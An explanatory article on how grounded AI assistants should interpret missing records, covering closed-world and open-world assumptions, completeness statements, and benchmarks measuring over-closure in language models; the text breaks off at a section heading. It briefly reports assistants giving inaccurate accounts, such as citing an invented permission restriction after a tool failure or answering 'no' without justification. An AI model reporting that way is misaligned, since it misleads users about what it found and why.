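# Closed-World and Open-World Assumptions in AI Assistants That Answer from Sources

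## What "no answer found" can mean

A grounded assistant is a language model that an organisation has set up to answer from a given source, such as a set of documents, a database, or a search engine or other tool. Employees use these assistants to ask about leave or company policy, and insurance officers use them to look up claims. When an assistant finds no answer, database theory offers two ways to interpret the result. The closed-world assumption treats whatever the source does not state or imply as false, while the open-world assumption treats whatever the source neither states, implies nor rules out as unknown. People switch between the two without noticing. They infer that someone missing from the payroll is not an employee, but they do not infer that someone missing from an address book has no address. A language model also needs some basis for choosing between the assumptions, and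 the text it receives often contains none.

### From question to answer

Google Cloud defines grounding as the ability to connect a model's output to verifiable sources, and it offers sources ranging from Google Search to a customer's own document store. Microsoft describes a similar process for 365 Copilot, which supplements an employee's request with material from the emails, chats and documents that the employee can open, then sends it all to the model.

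Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. The system searches the source for passages relevant to the question and puts them in the model's prompt before the model writes an answer. IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?* compares this to an open-book exam and gives the example of Alice, an employee who wants to know whether she can take her holiday in half days. The system finds her remaining allowance in the personnel files and the half-day rule in company policy, and adds both to her question. The model then writes a reply with links.

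A good deal of information can go missing in the search step. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. Before any question arrives, the system cuts each document into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts each question the same way and fetches the k chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's, where engineers choose k. It may reorder the chunks and trim them to fit the prompt. The model receives only what is left. If the source is a database, a query usually replaces this similarity search and returns rows instead of passages.

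A model can also answer from model memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without any source. Lewis and colleagues call the model's trained weights "parametric memory" and the document index "non-parametric memory". Given the words "The Sun" and no documents, their model completed the Hemingway title *The Sun Also Rises*. Model memory does not change when engineers replace the index to reflect new facts. A single sentence can draw on both, and a reader usually cannot tell from the wording which of them supplied a given fact.

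If neither yields an answer, the model should abstain. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as "the refusal to answer a query", which includes refusing harmful requests. Here it means only declining to answer and admitting that the knowledge or evidence is lacking. *Twin Worlds* (2026) also uses the word both for questions beyond a model's knowledge and for questions beyond the available evidence. In an example from IBM Research, Alice asks a chatbot how many days of maternity leave she gets, and the chatbot, which has no access to the policy, replies, "Take as long as you want." IBM's Luis Lastras says it should have told her it didn't know or asked her further questions, since the entitlement depends on where her home office is. Asking questions seems better, because it shows Alice what information is missing.

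### No row for Dana

Suppose a company keeps a training register with one row for each course an employee completes. A safety manager asks the company's assistant whether Dana has completed fire-safety training. The assistant looks her up and finds no row.

In England and Wales, the *Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005* requires employers to give staff adequate fire-safety training when they are first employed, again when a change of duties or equipment exposes them to new risks, and periodically where appropriate. But the article on training does not require a list of who attended. A separate article requires employers with five or more staff to record their fire-safety arrangements, which is not the same as keeping a row for each person. The completeness of the register therefore depends largely on the company's own habits.

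The obvious reading is that Dana has not done the training. For the missing row to prove it, a chain of conditions has to hold:

completed → recorded → visible to this user → returned by the search → read by the model

The assistant can treat a missing row as proof that Dana did not complete the course, and answer "no", only if her completing it would have led to a row the assistant could find. Someone would have to have recorded the training, this user's account would need to be able to see the row, and every other step would have to work too. If any step fails, Dana may or may not have completed the course.

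A missing record can be weak evidence that something didn't happen, even when most events are recorded. For example, if 900 of a company's 1,000 people have trained and its register captures 95% of completed courses, a rate most companies would be pleased with, the register will have no row for the 100 who never trained and 45 who did. A manager who relied on "no" for those 145 people would be wrong about 31% of them.

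**The register covers only some years or sites.** The company may have started it in 2021, and Dana's 2019 training was recorded on paper. Or it may cover only the Leeds office, and Dana worked in Cardiff until March. Every row in the register can be correct and hers still be missing. The query result doesn't show this, because a register's limits are usually described in a manual or known only to a colleague.

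**The search missed the row.** A clerk may have entered Dana under a former surname, or logged the course as "FS-01". Barnett and colleagues find three points in a text search where an existing answer can be lost. It can rank too low to make the top k, the system can drop it when trimming the passages, or the model can miss it in the prompt. They separate these failures from questions that the documents cannot answer, which they label "missing content". *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) uses the same label for nearly the reverse, information that is in the knowledge base but that the search fails to locate, so two teams reporting "missing content" may have opposite problems. The same review also lists stale indexes. If Dana trained yesterday and the index dates from last week, the search won't find her row even though it is in the register.

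Text search tools return their best-ranked passages whether or not any of them contains the answer. As *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) puts it, "a miss looks exactly like a hit". The model might receive rows for Diana and Daniel and a page of fire-safety policy, all on topic but none about Dana.

**The answer may be in a record the assistant can't see.** Copilot can reach only what the signed-in employee has permission to open, and other systems apply similar limits record by record. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an insurance officer may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. A system can enforce this by removing forbidden items after the search and before the model sees the results, or the database can hide them earlier. In an example from PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, an administrator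 who violates the policy by connecting over a network gets "(0 rows)" from a table that has three. Arch Linux's manual page for *CREATE POLICY*, the command that creates such rules, states that hidden rows are typically "silently suppressed; no error is reported".

The row is omitted silently because telling this manager that Dana has a row they may not read would already disclose something about Dana. But silent omission can also cause problems. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that it could be "disastrous" in a backup, and PostgreSQL provides a setting that raises an error whenever a policy would filter the results. Microsoft (2026) has partly followed this approach in Copilot, which since July has shown a standard message when a data-loss-prevention policy blocks content, so that users do not mistake the restriction for a service fault. The message covers only those policies, not ordinary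 file permissions, which are a separate mechanism.

**The database call failed.** *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of failure. In a signalled failure, such as a timeout or a server error, the tool's reply carries an error status. In an unsignalled failure, the status is "ok" but the content is unusable because it is empty, redacted, cut off, or garbled. A model can then misread missing data as zero or "none". The paper also counts a reply stating that the query ran and returned no rows as an unsignalled failure. That classification suits the paper's questions, which ask for values that ought to exist, such as an account balance. It would not suit Dana's case without a further check, because the same reply from a complete register is the evidence that supports "no".

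A tool can also work correctly but be unable to provide the answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes a necessary tool that keeps failing from a set of tools that could never do the job. For example, if the lookup returns only job titles and start dates, retrying it will not produce a training record.

### Two questions the register cannot settle

Now the safety manager asks in what year the fire regulation was passed. Ministers made the Order on 7 June 2005, and that date is public, but the company's files call it only "the fire order" and give no date. For a system instructed to use only company files, this is what Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, call an "out-of-database" request, one that is relevant to the knowledge base but has no answer in it. The model may well have learned the year in training, but even a correct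 answer from that source would break its instructions, and the manager would have no document to check it against.

Even a fact this simple needs checking. The original text brought most of the Order into force on 1 April 2006, but an amendment that took effect on 31 March changed the date to 1 October 2006, so an old copy gives the wrong month. The right year also depends on the question, because ministers made the Order in a different year from the one in which the duties began.

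Her last question is whether the regulation will change in the next ten years. Nobody can answer that. The early amendment shows that such rules do change, which is a reason to expect a revision at some point, but it doesn't show whether one will come within ten years. Wen and colleagues count questions "beyond what any human or model could possibly know" among the grounds for abstaining. Read literally, Peng and colleagues' definition of "out-of-database" would cover both this question and the one about the year, since the company's files answer neither. But the manager can look up the year in a minute on the government's legislation website, while no website can tell her whether the regulation will change.

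### What the manager does next

| Why no answer came back | What the safety manager should do |
|---|---|
| Dana has not trained, and the register is complete | Book her on the next course |
| The register leaves out her site or year | Ask the other site, or look in the older files |
| The search missed her row | Search again by staff number or former name |
| The assistant may not see the row | Ask a colleague who has access |
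| The database call failed | Try again, then report the fault |
| The answer is public but not in the company's files | Look it up in the legislation |
| Nobody has the answer | Stop searching, and check the law from time to time |

"No" is the right answer in only one of these cases. If the search missed a row and the assistant answers "no", a trained employee has to repeat a course she has already completed, and an audit may record a breach that never happened. "No" is a forecast when it answers the question about the next ten years, and it makes no sense as an answer to the question about the year.

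"I don't know" is safer and often true, but it gives the manager nothing to act on. She cannot tell whether the information is missing from the model, the register or human knowledge. If the register is complete, "I don't know" is also wrong, because a missing record means the person is untrained, and that person stays at work while the manager looks for a record that does not exist. A false explanation can be worse than none. Sethi and colleagues use the term "unfaithful refusal" for withholding a value and citing an invented restriction. If the server has timed out and the assistant reports that it lacks permission, the manager will ask the personnel department for access she already has.

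Research on abstention has tended to merge these cases too. Wen and colleagues model refusal as a number r between 0 and 1, which depends on how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the question and response accord with human values. If any of the three scores is zero, r equals 1 and the system abstains completely, so r can't be used to tell which score caused the abstention. The answerability score itself combines questions that lack sufficient context with questions nobody knows the answer to. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, instructs its automated grader to accept an admission that the answer "is unknown or is out of scope of its knowledge". That is reasonable enough for testing whether a model abstains at all, but the safety manager needs to know which of the two applies, because she should search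 elsewhere only if the gap is in the model's own knowledge.

She needs to know when a missing row justifies answering "no", and whether current language models can identify those cases reliably enough for her to act on the answer.

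## Closed-world, open-world and partly complete sources

The safety manager's problem predates language models. In the 1970s, computer scientists were writing programs that answered questions by proving the answers from a database of facts and rules, and they had to decide what a program should conclude when it found no proof. Raymond Reiter of the University of British Columbia named the two policies the closed-world and open-world assumptions. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977), a technical report that became a book chapter in 1978, starts with an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, Reiter concludes that it does not. The airline therefore doesn't need to store every pair of cities that the flight does not connect.

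### Reiter's rule

Reiter shows what happens without that convention in a school with four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four recorded facts:

| Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | teaches | teaches | |
| b | | teaches | |
| c | | | teaches |
| d | | | |

Under the open-world assumption, a program asked who does not teach B would return no names. It could return c only if it could prove that c does not teach B, and the four facts don't rule out that c teaches B. Reiter calls this result counterintuitive, since anyone reading the table would answer c and d.

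The school could get the intuitive answer by storing all eight blanks as negative facts. In a real database that soon becomes absurd. A company with 1,000 employees and 40 courses has 40,000 pairs of employee and course, and most people take a handful. The closed-world assumption lets the blanks stand for the negative facts. Formally, take every atomic fact, meaning a single relation applied to named things, such as "c teaches B". If the database does not prove it, add its negation. Then answer the question from the enlarged database:

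closed-world answers = whatever follows from DB ∪ {not F : F is an atomic fact that DB does not prove}

For the school, the rule adds eight negations. Two of them are "c does not teach B" and "d does not teach B", so the answer is c and d.

The closed-world assumption treats a fact as false only if the database cannot prove it, and a database can prove facts it does not contain. Another of Reiter's examples is a parts inventory with four widgets and a rule that a company called Foobar supplies all widgets. The inventory has no row listing Foobar as the supplier of the first widget, but the rule proves that it is, so the closed-world assumption does not treat this fact as false. Similarly, if the company's site induction always includes fire-safety training, a row for Dana's induction proves that she has had the training. An assistant that looks only for a row under the fire course will wrongly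 conclude that she has not.

A program doesn't have to write out the negations, because Reiter proved that it can compute closed-world answers from open-world lookups and set operations. To find who doesn't teach B, it takes the list of teachers, {a, b, c, d}, and subtracts those who do, {a, b}. Reiter also proved that for a simple positive question, such as who teaches B, the two assumptions give the same answers as long as the enlarged database is consistent. If Dana has a row, the answer is "yes" under either assumption. The choice between them matters only when the answer depends on something being absent.

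The subtraction also uses the list of teachers. If the school hired a fifth teacher last week and nobody has added her to the list, the answer leaves her out even if the teaching table is perfect.

Reiter writes that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If we did not know whether a teaches C, we could not let the blank in that cell stand for "no". He thought the presumption was warranted in most applications, though it is easier to accept for an airline's flight list than for a folder of company documents. His summary at the end of the report omits this condition, shortening the rule to "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". The rule also provides no way to detect missing facts. If a does teach C but the school forgot to record it, the program will infer that a does not, and the output will look like any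 other answer.

### When the rule contradicts the database

The rule makes some databases inconsistent. Suppose the register for a course on 4 May has a row for Omar and a note from the trainer that one illegible signature belongs to either Priya or Sam. The database does not prove that Priya attended or that Sam attended, so the rule adds "Priya did not attend" and "Sam did not attend". Together, these contradict the note, and in classical logic a contradiction proves everything, including that Omar both did and did not attend. Reiter gives the simplest case, a database containing only "Pa or Pb".

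He then identified a large class of databases that avoid this problem. A database is Horn if each of its statements, written as a list of alternatives joined by "or", has at most one alternative that is not negated. A plain fact such as "c teaches C" qualifies, as does an if-then rule with a single conclusion, because "if x then y" is equivalent to "not x, or y". The trainer's note does not qualify, because it has two alternatives that are not negated. Reiter proved that a consistent Horn database stays consistent under the closed-world assumption. The facts that can be proved from such a database already satisfy every statement in it, so denying all other facts cannot cause a conflict. Being Horn is a sufficient condition, but Reiter knew of no exact description of the databases that stay consistent.

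An ordinary table of rows is Horn, so a training register will not contradict itself in this way. But a register that omits some completed courses is consistent under the closed-world assumption and still wrong about the people who completed them. Company documents have both problems, because they are incomplete and people often write "or" in them.

In 1982, Minker proposed the generalised closed-world assumption to handle databases with such alternatives. It denies a fact only if the fact is absent from every minimal way of making the database true. The illegible signature leaves two minimal ways, one in which Omar and Priya attended and one in which Omar and Sam did. Whether Priya or Sam attended therefore stays undecided, but the answer for Dana, who appears in neither, is still "no".

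*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) gave programmers a form of the rule that they could run. A program may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Reiter's rule requires determining whether a proof exists, which no program can always do in richer logical languages. Clark's version requires only that the search for a proof has ended, and if the search never ends, the program infers nothing. Using the rule means assuming a "completed" database, in which each definition gives all the ways for something to be true and different names stand for different things. Clark showed that everything the rule infers follows from the completed database. *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar et al., 1983) proved that for Horn programs the rule also finds every negative fact that the completed database implies.

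### What an incomplete database can still settle

Database theorists treat gaps more generally by considering every complete database that the incomplete one could be part of. *Research Directions for Principles of Data Management* (2017) defines certain answers as true in all of these complete databases, and dates the idea to the late 1970s. A possible answer is true in at least one of them. *Uncertainty Annotated Databases* (2019) illustrates the difference with uncertain map locations. One place is in Lasalle, New York, in both possible versions of the data, so that row is certain. A row that puts another place in Tucson, Arizona, is only possible.

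The course on 4 May works the same way. If the register is complete apart from the illegible signature, there are two possible complete databases, {Omar, Priya} and {Omar, Sam}. Omar is in both, so he certainly attended. Priya and Sam are each in only one, so each possibly attended. The question "Did Priya or Sam attend?" has a certain "yes", although neither of them is a certain answer to "Who attended?" Dana is in neither database, so she certainly did not attend. A missing value in a row, which SQL marks with a null, can also allow several complete databases.

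If we no longer assume that the register is otherwise complete, the complete databases include some in which Dana attended and nobody wrote it down, so her "no" is no longer certain. For a plain table of rows, the open-world assumption allows any set of extra rows to be true, so a row's absence never shows that it is false. Under the closed-world assumption, the only complete database is the table itself. A statement that part of the table is complete falls between the two, because it rules out extra rows only in that part.

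*Research Directions for Principles of Data Management* describes certain answers as the standard approach wherever data may be incomplete, but also as usually intractable to compute. For one employee and one course, the manager can still do the reasoning in her head.

### Sources that are complete in part

Most real sources need something between the closed-world and open-world assumptions. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small knowledge base that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland. Under the closed-world assumption, one would correctly conclude that she was not an Australian citizen, but also wrongly conclude that she was not a French citizen, because the knowledge base lacks that fact. Under the open-world assumption, both questions remain undecided.

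A system can also be closed for one kind of fact and open for another. *Abductive Equivalential Translation and its application to Natural Language Database Interfacing* (Rayner, 1993) describes CLARE, a program at the research institute SRI that answered typed questions about the institute's projects and payments. CLARE could answer "no" when asked whether Gordon had a car, because its employee table recorded who had one. It answered "don't know" when asked whether Peter had a dog, because no table contained information about dogs.

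Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, made the boundary explicit in a software agent that carried out tasks on a Unix computer. The agent kept a database of facts, such as that the file paper.tex is in the directory /tex. It kept a separate database recording where those facts were complete, which the researchers call local closed world information. The Unix command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. After running it on /tex, the agent stored each file it found, and also stored a statement that it now had all the files in /tex. To decide whether something was true, it followed these steps:

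1. If the fact is in the database, return the value stored there, true or false.
2. If it is not, but a completeness statement covers it, return "false".
3. Otherwise return "unknown".

If a file called foo is missing from the stored list for /tex, the agent concludes that foo is not there. It concludes nothing about a directory it has never listed. Golden and colleagues say that "the agent is not making a closed world assumption", because it has run a command that yields complete information. But a plain "ls" leaves out files whose names begin with a dot, so it would support conclusions only about the other files.

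On 22 file-handling problems, the agent executed 55 steps with completeness statements and 724 without them. Nine of the problems had no solution, and the agent could abandon these quickly once it knew that further listing would turn up nothing new. Without the statements it kept looking, and it failed to finish eight of the problems within 100 seconds of computing time. Golden and colleagues give the example of searching for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. If the agent knows that the airline lists all its own flights, it can stop when it finds none below that price, whereas it would otherwise have to check with every travel agent.

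Under the local closed-world assumption, a missing fact counts as false only in the parts of a source that someone has declared complete. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas use this name, now the usual one, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*. The rows of a source look the same under the closed-world, open-world and local closed-world assumptions. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) can therefore test language models on identical facts under all three by changing a few lines of the prompt. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) likewise varies what a model learns about coverage while keeping the facts the same.

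A Unix agent can get a complete directory listing by running a command, but when people fill in the tables, somebody has to declare which parts are complete. Razniewski (2014), in *Query-driven Data Completeness Management*, developed a theory of such declarations while working with the school department of the Italian province of Bolzano, where schools sent in their data late and by many routes, including phone calls. The theory compares an ideal database, which contains every true fact of the relevant kind, with the available database, which contains the facts people have entered. Razniewski assumes that the available database may be missing facts but contains no false ones. A question is complete if it has the same answer in both databases. Since nobody has the ideal database to check against, the theory relies on completeness statements, each of which asserts that every row of an ideal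 table that meets a given condition is also in the available table.

People already publish informal statements of this sort. Razniewski and colleagues found a statement on Wikipedia that a list of Argentinian Nobel laureates is complete, and a similar one on IMDb about a film's cast. A known total can also show whether a list is complete. If Marie Curie won 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two, it has about 5.4% of them, so a prize's absence doesn't show that she didn't win it. If the known total equals the number of entries, the list is complete.

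When a source doesn't state which of its parts are complete, some systems use a default. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) describes the partial completeness assumption: if a source lists at least one value for a person and a relation, it lists them all. If it lists none, the assumption implies nothing. This is more cautious than treating the whole source as complete, and Razniewski and colleagues report that it often holds. But it fails on their own example, because the entry for Curie lists only one of her three citizenships and the assumption would treat that list as complete.

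Closing only part of a source can also make reasoning harder. *Partially Finite Model Reasoning in Description Logics* (2026) notes that some combinations of open-world knowledge with closed-world rules increase the computation needed or make questions undecidable, meaning that no program can answer all of them. A register with a few plain statements about sites and dates is far too simple to cause these problems.

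### The condition for a justified no

The condition for a justified "no" follows from these definitions. Let Q be the query scope, the set of facts that would each make the answer "yes". For "Has Dana completed fire-safety training?", Q includes her completing it at any site on any date. Let C be the range over which the source is complete, so that every true fact in C is stated in the source or follows from it. Now suppose the source neither states nor implies any fact in Q.

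When a search finds no matching fact, the answer is "no" if all of Q lies inside C, because the source would contain any true fact in Q. If part of Q lies outside C, a fact in that part could be true but missing from the source. Dana has trained in some of the complete databases that remain possible but not in others, so the answer is "unknown". Absence therefore justifies "no" only when the source is complete over a range that contains the whole query scope. Other evidence can make up for missing records. For example, if the Cardiff office confirms that it never ran the course, the manager no longer needs Cardiff's records.

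An assistant that applies the closed-world assumption to every source will answer "no" even when a source is too incomplete to justify it. This error is over-closure. Applying the open-world assumption to every source leads to under-closure, where the assistant answers "unknown" even though the source is complete enough to justify "no".

Suppose the training register is complete for every course held at Leeds since January 2021, and contains no row for Dana.

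| Question | Is the register complete over the query scope? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has Dana completed the course at Leeds since January 2021? | Yes | No |
| Has Dana completed the course at any site since January 2021? | No, other sites are missing | Unknown |
| Has Dana ever completed the course at Leeds? | No, earlier years are missing | Unknown |
| How many people have completed the course at any site? | No | At least as many as have rows |

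The questions that get "unknown" are the ones a manager would naturally ask. A manager who wants to know whether Dana is safe to work won't add "at Leeds since January 2021". If the assistant silently narrows the question to what the register covers, it will answer "no" to a question the manager did not ask.

"Complete for Leeds" is ambiguous too. It could mean every course held at Leeds, or every course taken by Leeds employees, wherever they took it. On the second reading, the register justifies a "no" for all sites within its dates, but only if Dana is a Leeds employee, which the manager has to establish from another source. If Dana moved from Cardiff in March and her transfer hasn't been processed, the completeness statement does not yet reliably apply to her.

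Corman, Nutt and Savković (2024), in *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries*, study what to do when a question's scope is too wide for a database to answer completely. They imagine a school database for Bolzano that is complete for primary schools, for pupils in the district of Merano, and for primary pupils who learn English. Someone asks which pupils at Merano's primary schools learn a language. The database may not be able to list them all, because it may lack records of who learns other languages, such as French. The questioner can either narrow the question to pupils who learn English or widen it to all pupils at those schools. The database can answer both versions in full, and the wider answer is sure to include everyone the questioner wanted.

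Both moves are useful to an assistant. Narrowing gives the manager a reliable partial answer: Dana has not completed the course at Leeds since January 2021. Widening can produce a "no" that the original question did not seem to allow. A child missing from the complete list of pupils at Merano's primary schools cannot be one of the language learners there, however incomplete the language records are. Similarly, someone missing from a complete staff list cannot be a trained employee, even if the training register is unreliable.

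A "yes" can also depend on completeness. To confirm that everyone at Leeds has trained, the manager needs a complete list of the people there. Golden and colleagues' agent had the same problem with orders like "make all files in this directory write-protected", because it could not confirm that it had finished without establishing that it had seen all the files. Questions about totals can require complete records too. CLARE's records showed that Peter had booked 165 hours to a project. It answered "yes" when asked whether he had booked less than 200 hours, and "no" when asked whether he had booked less than 100. In both cases it assumed that the question concerned the period its records covered. If the question covers all his time on the project, the "no" is safer, because missing timesheets can only raise the total.

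### From "not recorded" to "false"

Rayner separates two statements that people run together when they read a table. One is that Dana has completed the course. The other is that the database contains a record, under an identifier that stands for Dana, of her completing the course. The closed-world assumption is always safe for the second, because a complete search of the database settles what it contains. Getting from there to the first takes further premises. For Dana they come to this:

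1. The query returned every matching row in the register.
2. The register has a row for every completed course in its range.
3. It already had those rows when the assistant looked.
4. A row for Dana would carry the name or number that the assistant searched for.
5. The manager and the people who keep the register mean the same thing by "completed fire-safety training".
6. Every way in which Dana could have completed the training lies within the register's range.

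If all six conditions are true, Dana has not completed the training. The first is false if the search fails or a row is hidden, and the last concerns the scope of the query. The other four depend on how people keep the register.

**Someone has to confirm that the records are complete**, because the rows cannot show whether any are missing. As Razniewski puts it, "one cannot see what is not present". The best assurance comes from how the records are created. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of student enrolment, where a person becomes a student by completing a formal sign-up process, so an unrecorded student is nearly impossible by definition. Reiter's airline example is persuasive for much the same reason, since the airline decides which flights exist and has to list them to sell seats. A training register gives weaker assurance, because Dana can take the course and leave before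 anyone enters her name. The company could change that by issuing certificates only from the register and counting nobody as trained without one. Then a missing row would show that she holds no valid certificate, although she might still know what the course taught.

Razniewski shows how a system can also verify that data is complete from the state of the process that produces it, instead of relying on someone's assertion. Suppose the register's software marks a course as closed only after the trainer has entered every attendee. An assistant can then answer "no" when asked whether an unlisted person attended, provided the course is marked closed.

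Information about completeness can be lost when data is converted to another format. *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) describes converting records from the Biodiversity Exploratories, an ecological research programme, into a knowledge graph. The original forms let researchers select "none", for example if they had investigated no species or other taxa for a publication. In the graph, "none" became the absence of a link, because the team had no time to find a way to keep the information. Under the open-world assumption, a missing link leaves open the possibility that the researchers did investigate some taxa, so an assistant that answers from the graph would have to say "unknown".

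Statistical estimates of completeness are a poor substitute for an assurance. Razniewski and colleagues survey many methods for making them, including one borrowed from biologists, who mark fish, release them and count how many marked fish they catch again. The manager could similarly check how many names from a sample of old sign-in sheets are in the register. But in the company with 900 trained and 100 untrained employees, "no" is right 99 times in 100 only if the register is missing at most one of the 900, and a sample of sign-in sheets will rarely establish that.

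For rare properties, by contrast, "no" is usually right even when the source is incomplete. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* points out that if a source does not list someone as president of a country, that person is most likely not a president. Likewise, if ten of the 1,000 employees are fire wardens and the list has only five of them, "no" is wrong for five of the 995 people who are not on it. That makes "no" a good guess, which is enough for many purposes. It is still not a justified no, and all the errors affect people who really are wardens.

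**A source may be complete only up to a certain date.** Razniewski tells a story about a school administrator who checks her figures two weeks after the school year ends and finds that the number of top grades in maths at middle schools has fallen by 37%. She suspects a new teaching method, but the database administrator eventually explains that the data hasn't arrived yet. The same figures might have been complete a month later. If the Leeds office enters its courses every Friday, a missing row on Thursday shows at most that Dana had not trained by the previous Friday.

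An assurance of completeness can also expire because the world changes. Suppose Golden and colleagues' agent has recorded the length of every file in a directory. If it then compresses one of them, the record is no longer complete. If it moves a new file in, that file's length may be missing too. The agent then withdraws or narrows its completeness statement, and it can restore the statement by checking the files again. This works as long as the agent makes the changes itself or is told about them. Other people also use the computer, so the researchers gave stored beliefs an expiry date. A register needs an expiry date too, because new completions keep arriving from people the assistant never deals with.

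**Names can make the argument fail** even when every row is present and up to date. Reiter's answer that c does not teach B assumes that b and c are different people. If they are one teacher's maiden and married names, c does teach B. Clark's completed database includes the assumption that different names stand for different things, and Rayner builds the naming convention into the rule that connects records to facts. He also notes that one identifier can name different objects in different contexts. With a common name, this causes the opposite error, because a row for another Dana would turn a correct "no" into a "yes". Staff numbers solve most of these problems if the manager's question and the register both use them.

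The wording of a question can also cause problems. Razniewski and colleagues observe that some relations have no clear ideal list. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether eating chocolate was also one of his hobbies, so no list of his hobbies could count as complete. "Completed fire-safety training" is clearer than "hobby", but still open to disagreement. A manager might accept a ten-minute talk at the start of a shift, while the personnel department leaves it out of the register because it counts only the half-day course.

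An assistant can seldom check every premise, but it can state the unchecked ones with its answer. CLARE did this in 1993. When a "no" depended on an assumption, it gave the answer as conditional and could tell the user the assumption. Its payment records went back only to 17 August 1988. When a user asked whether it knew of any payments on 5 May 1986, it replied that it did not know of any, rather than that there had been none, because that date fell outside the period it had to assume.

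## Tests of whether models know when a missing record means no

CLARE's programmers had written down which period its records covered. A language model usually has to judge coverage from the wording around the records, such as a title or a line in the prompt. Two benchmarks from 2026 test how models use that wording. Both change only what a missing fact means, so a model that looks at the facts alone will get some answers wrong. In CROWN-QA, the benchmark in *When Absence Is Evidence*, the model often has to infer the coverage from a description of the source. In ClosureBench, built by Belardinelli and colleagues, the prompt states how to treat missing facts.

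### One list, two sources

The controlled part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of examples. A program generated them from invented academic records, grant rules, medical contraindications, policies and conference catalogues. In one pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025, a fictional conference, published a paper whose title contains "structured prompt plans". Both examples show the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one example, the titles come from "the master index" for the proceedings, and the right answer is "no". In the other, they come from "the highlights digest", and the right answer is "unknown", because a digest leaves papers out.

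The evidence never contains the fact in question, so the model only has to choose between a justified no, which the benchmark calls "certified-negative", and "unknown".

If every complete source carried the words "this is the complete record", a model could pass by spotting them. The researchers therefore convey coverage in four ways, which would look something like this for the training register:

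| Level | How the text conveys coverage | Training-register version |
|---|---|---|
| L1, explicit | It states how complete the list is | "This is the complete list of course completions" |
| L2, paraphrased | It uses an equivalent phrase | "The official registry of all course completions" |
| L3, implicit | It only names the type of source | "The master index" or "the activity feed" |
| L4, adversarial | It mentions a complete source, but the records on display may not be all of it | "Personnel holds the full register. A team update lists these rows" |

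In half of the pairs, the source that doesn't justify "no" is partial. In the other half, it is complete but covers the wrong range, which the researchers call a scope mismatch. For example, the question asks about papers in all tracks of a conference, but the evidence is a complete index of only the main track. Other mismatches involve overlapping periods, a different population or a different attribute. The researchers rejected mismatches that a model could catch from an obvious difference in wording, such as one year in the question and another in the evidence.

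They measure the two errors separately, and then look at each pair as a whole:

over-closure rate = P(model answers "no" | the coverage does not justify "no")

under-closure rate = P(model answers "unknown" | the coverage justifies "no")

paired sensitivity = P(model answers "no" on the complete version and "unknown" on the other)

The bar means "given that", so each of the first two rates counts only the examples where that error is possible. A model that always answers "no" has an over-closure rate of 100%, an under-closure rate of 0% and a paired sensitivity of 0%, but its accuracy is still 50%. Answering by coin toss also gives 50% accuracy, but gets both versions right in a quarter of the pairs.

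### Too many answers of "no"

The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. When the prompt gave the two labels but no rule for choosing between them, the over-closure rates were 37.2% for Qwen, 40.8% for Haiku and 76.0% for Gemma. Under-closure rates were lower, at 21.6% for Qwen, 11.8% for Haiku and 0.9% for Gemma. Haiku got both versions right in 47.6% of pairs, Qwen in 42.8% and Gemma in 23.2%, which is slightly worse than choosing labels by coin flip.

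The effect of these rates on the safety manager would depend on how often her sources are complete. Suppose 100 of her questions turn up no matching record, and the source is complete enough to justify "no" for 20 of them. At its default rates, Haiku would answer "no" to about 18 of those 20 and about 33 of the other 80. Nearly two-thirds of its "no" answers would be unjustified, though some of those would happen to be true.

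The models did better on scope mismatches than on partial sources, even though a mismatch requires them to compare two ranges. By default, Haiku answered "no" to both versions in 67.9% of the pairs with a partial source and in 13.3% of those with a mismatch. For Gemma the figures were 97.9% and 53.9%. A mismatch gives the model two phrases to compare, such as "all tracks" and "main track", while a partial source may have only a word like "digest" to show that it is incomplete.

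That word had very little effect. On the L3 pairs, under the four prompts that *When Absence Is Evidence* examines most closely, models answered 82.4% to 100% of the complete versions correctly, but only 0% to 27.9% of the partial ones. A model that ignored the type of source would answer "no" equally often to both versions, and its over-closure and under-closure rates would add up to 100%. Under the default prompt, they add up to 89% for Qwen, 91% for Haiku and 100% for Gemma, so the phrase "highlights digest" made no difference to how often Gemma answered "no".

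Under those four prompts, no model got more than 31.6% right on any of the partial sources (activity feeds, update bulletins, highlights digests and briefing summaries), so one odd phrase can't explain the results. But these are only four terms, and the researchers put them all in the same sentence frame. The "complete" versions are also a little unclear. "The master index lists these titles" doesn't quite state that the index lists no others, so a cautious reader could defend "unknown". This explains few of the models' errors, which were nearly all on the partial versions.

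### Prompts that move the error

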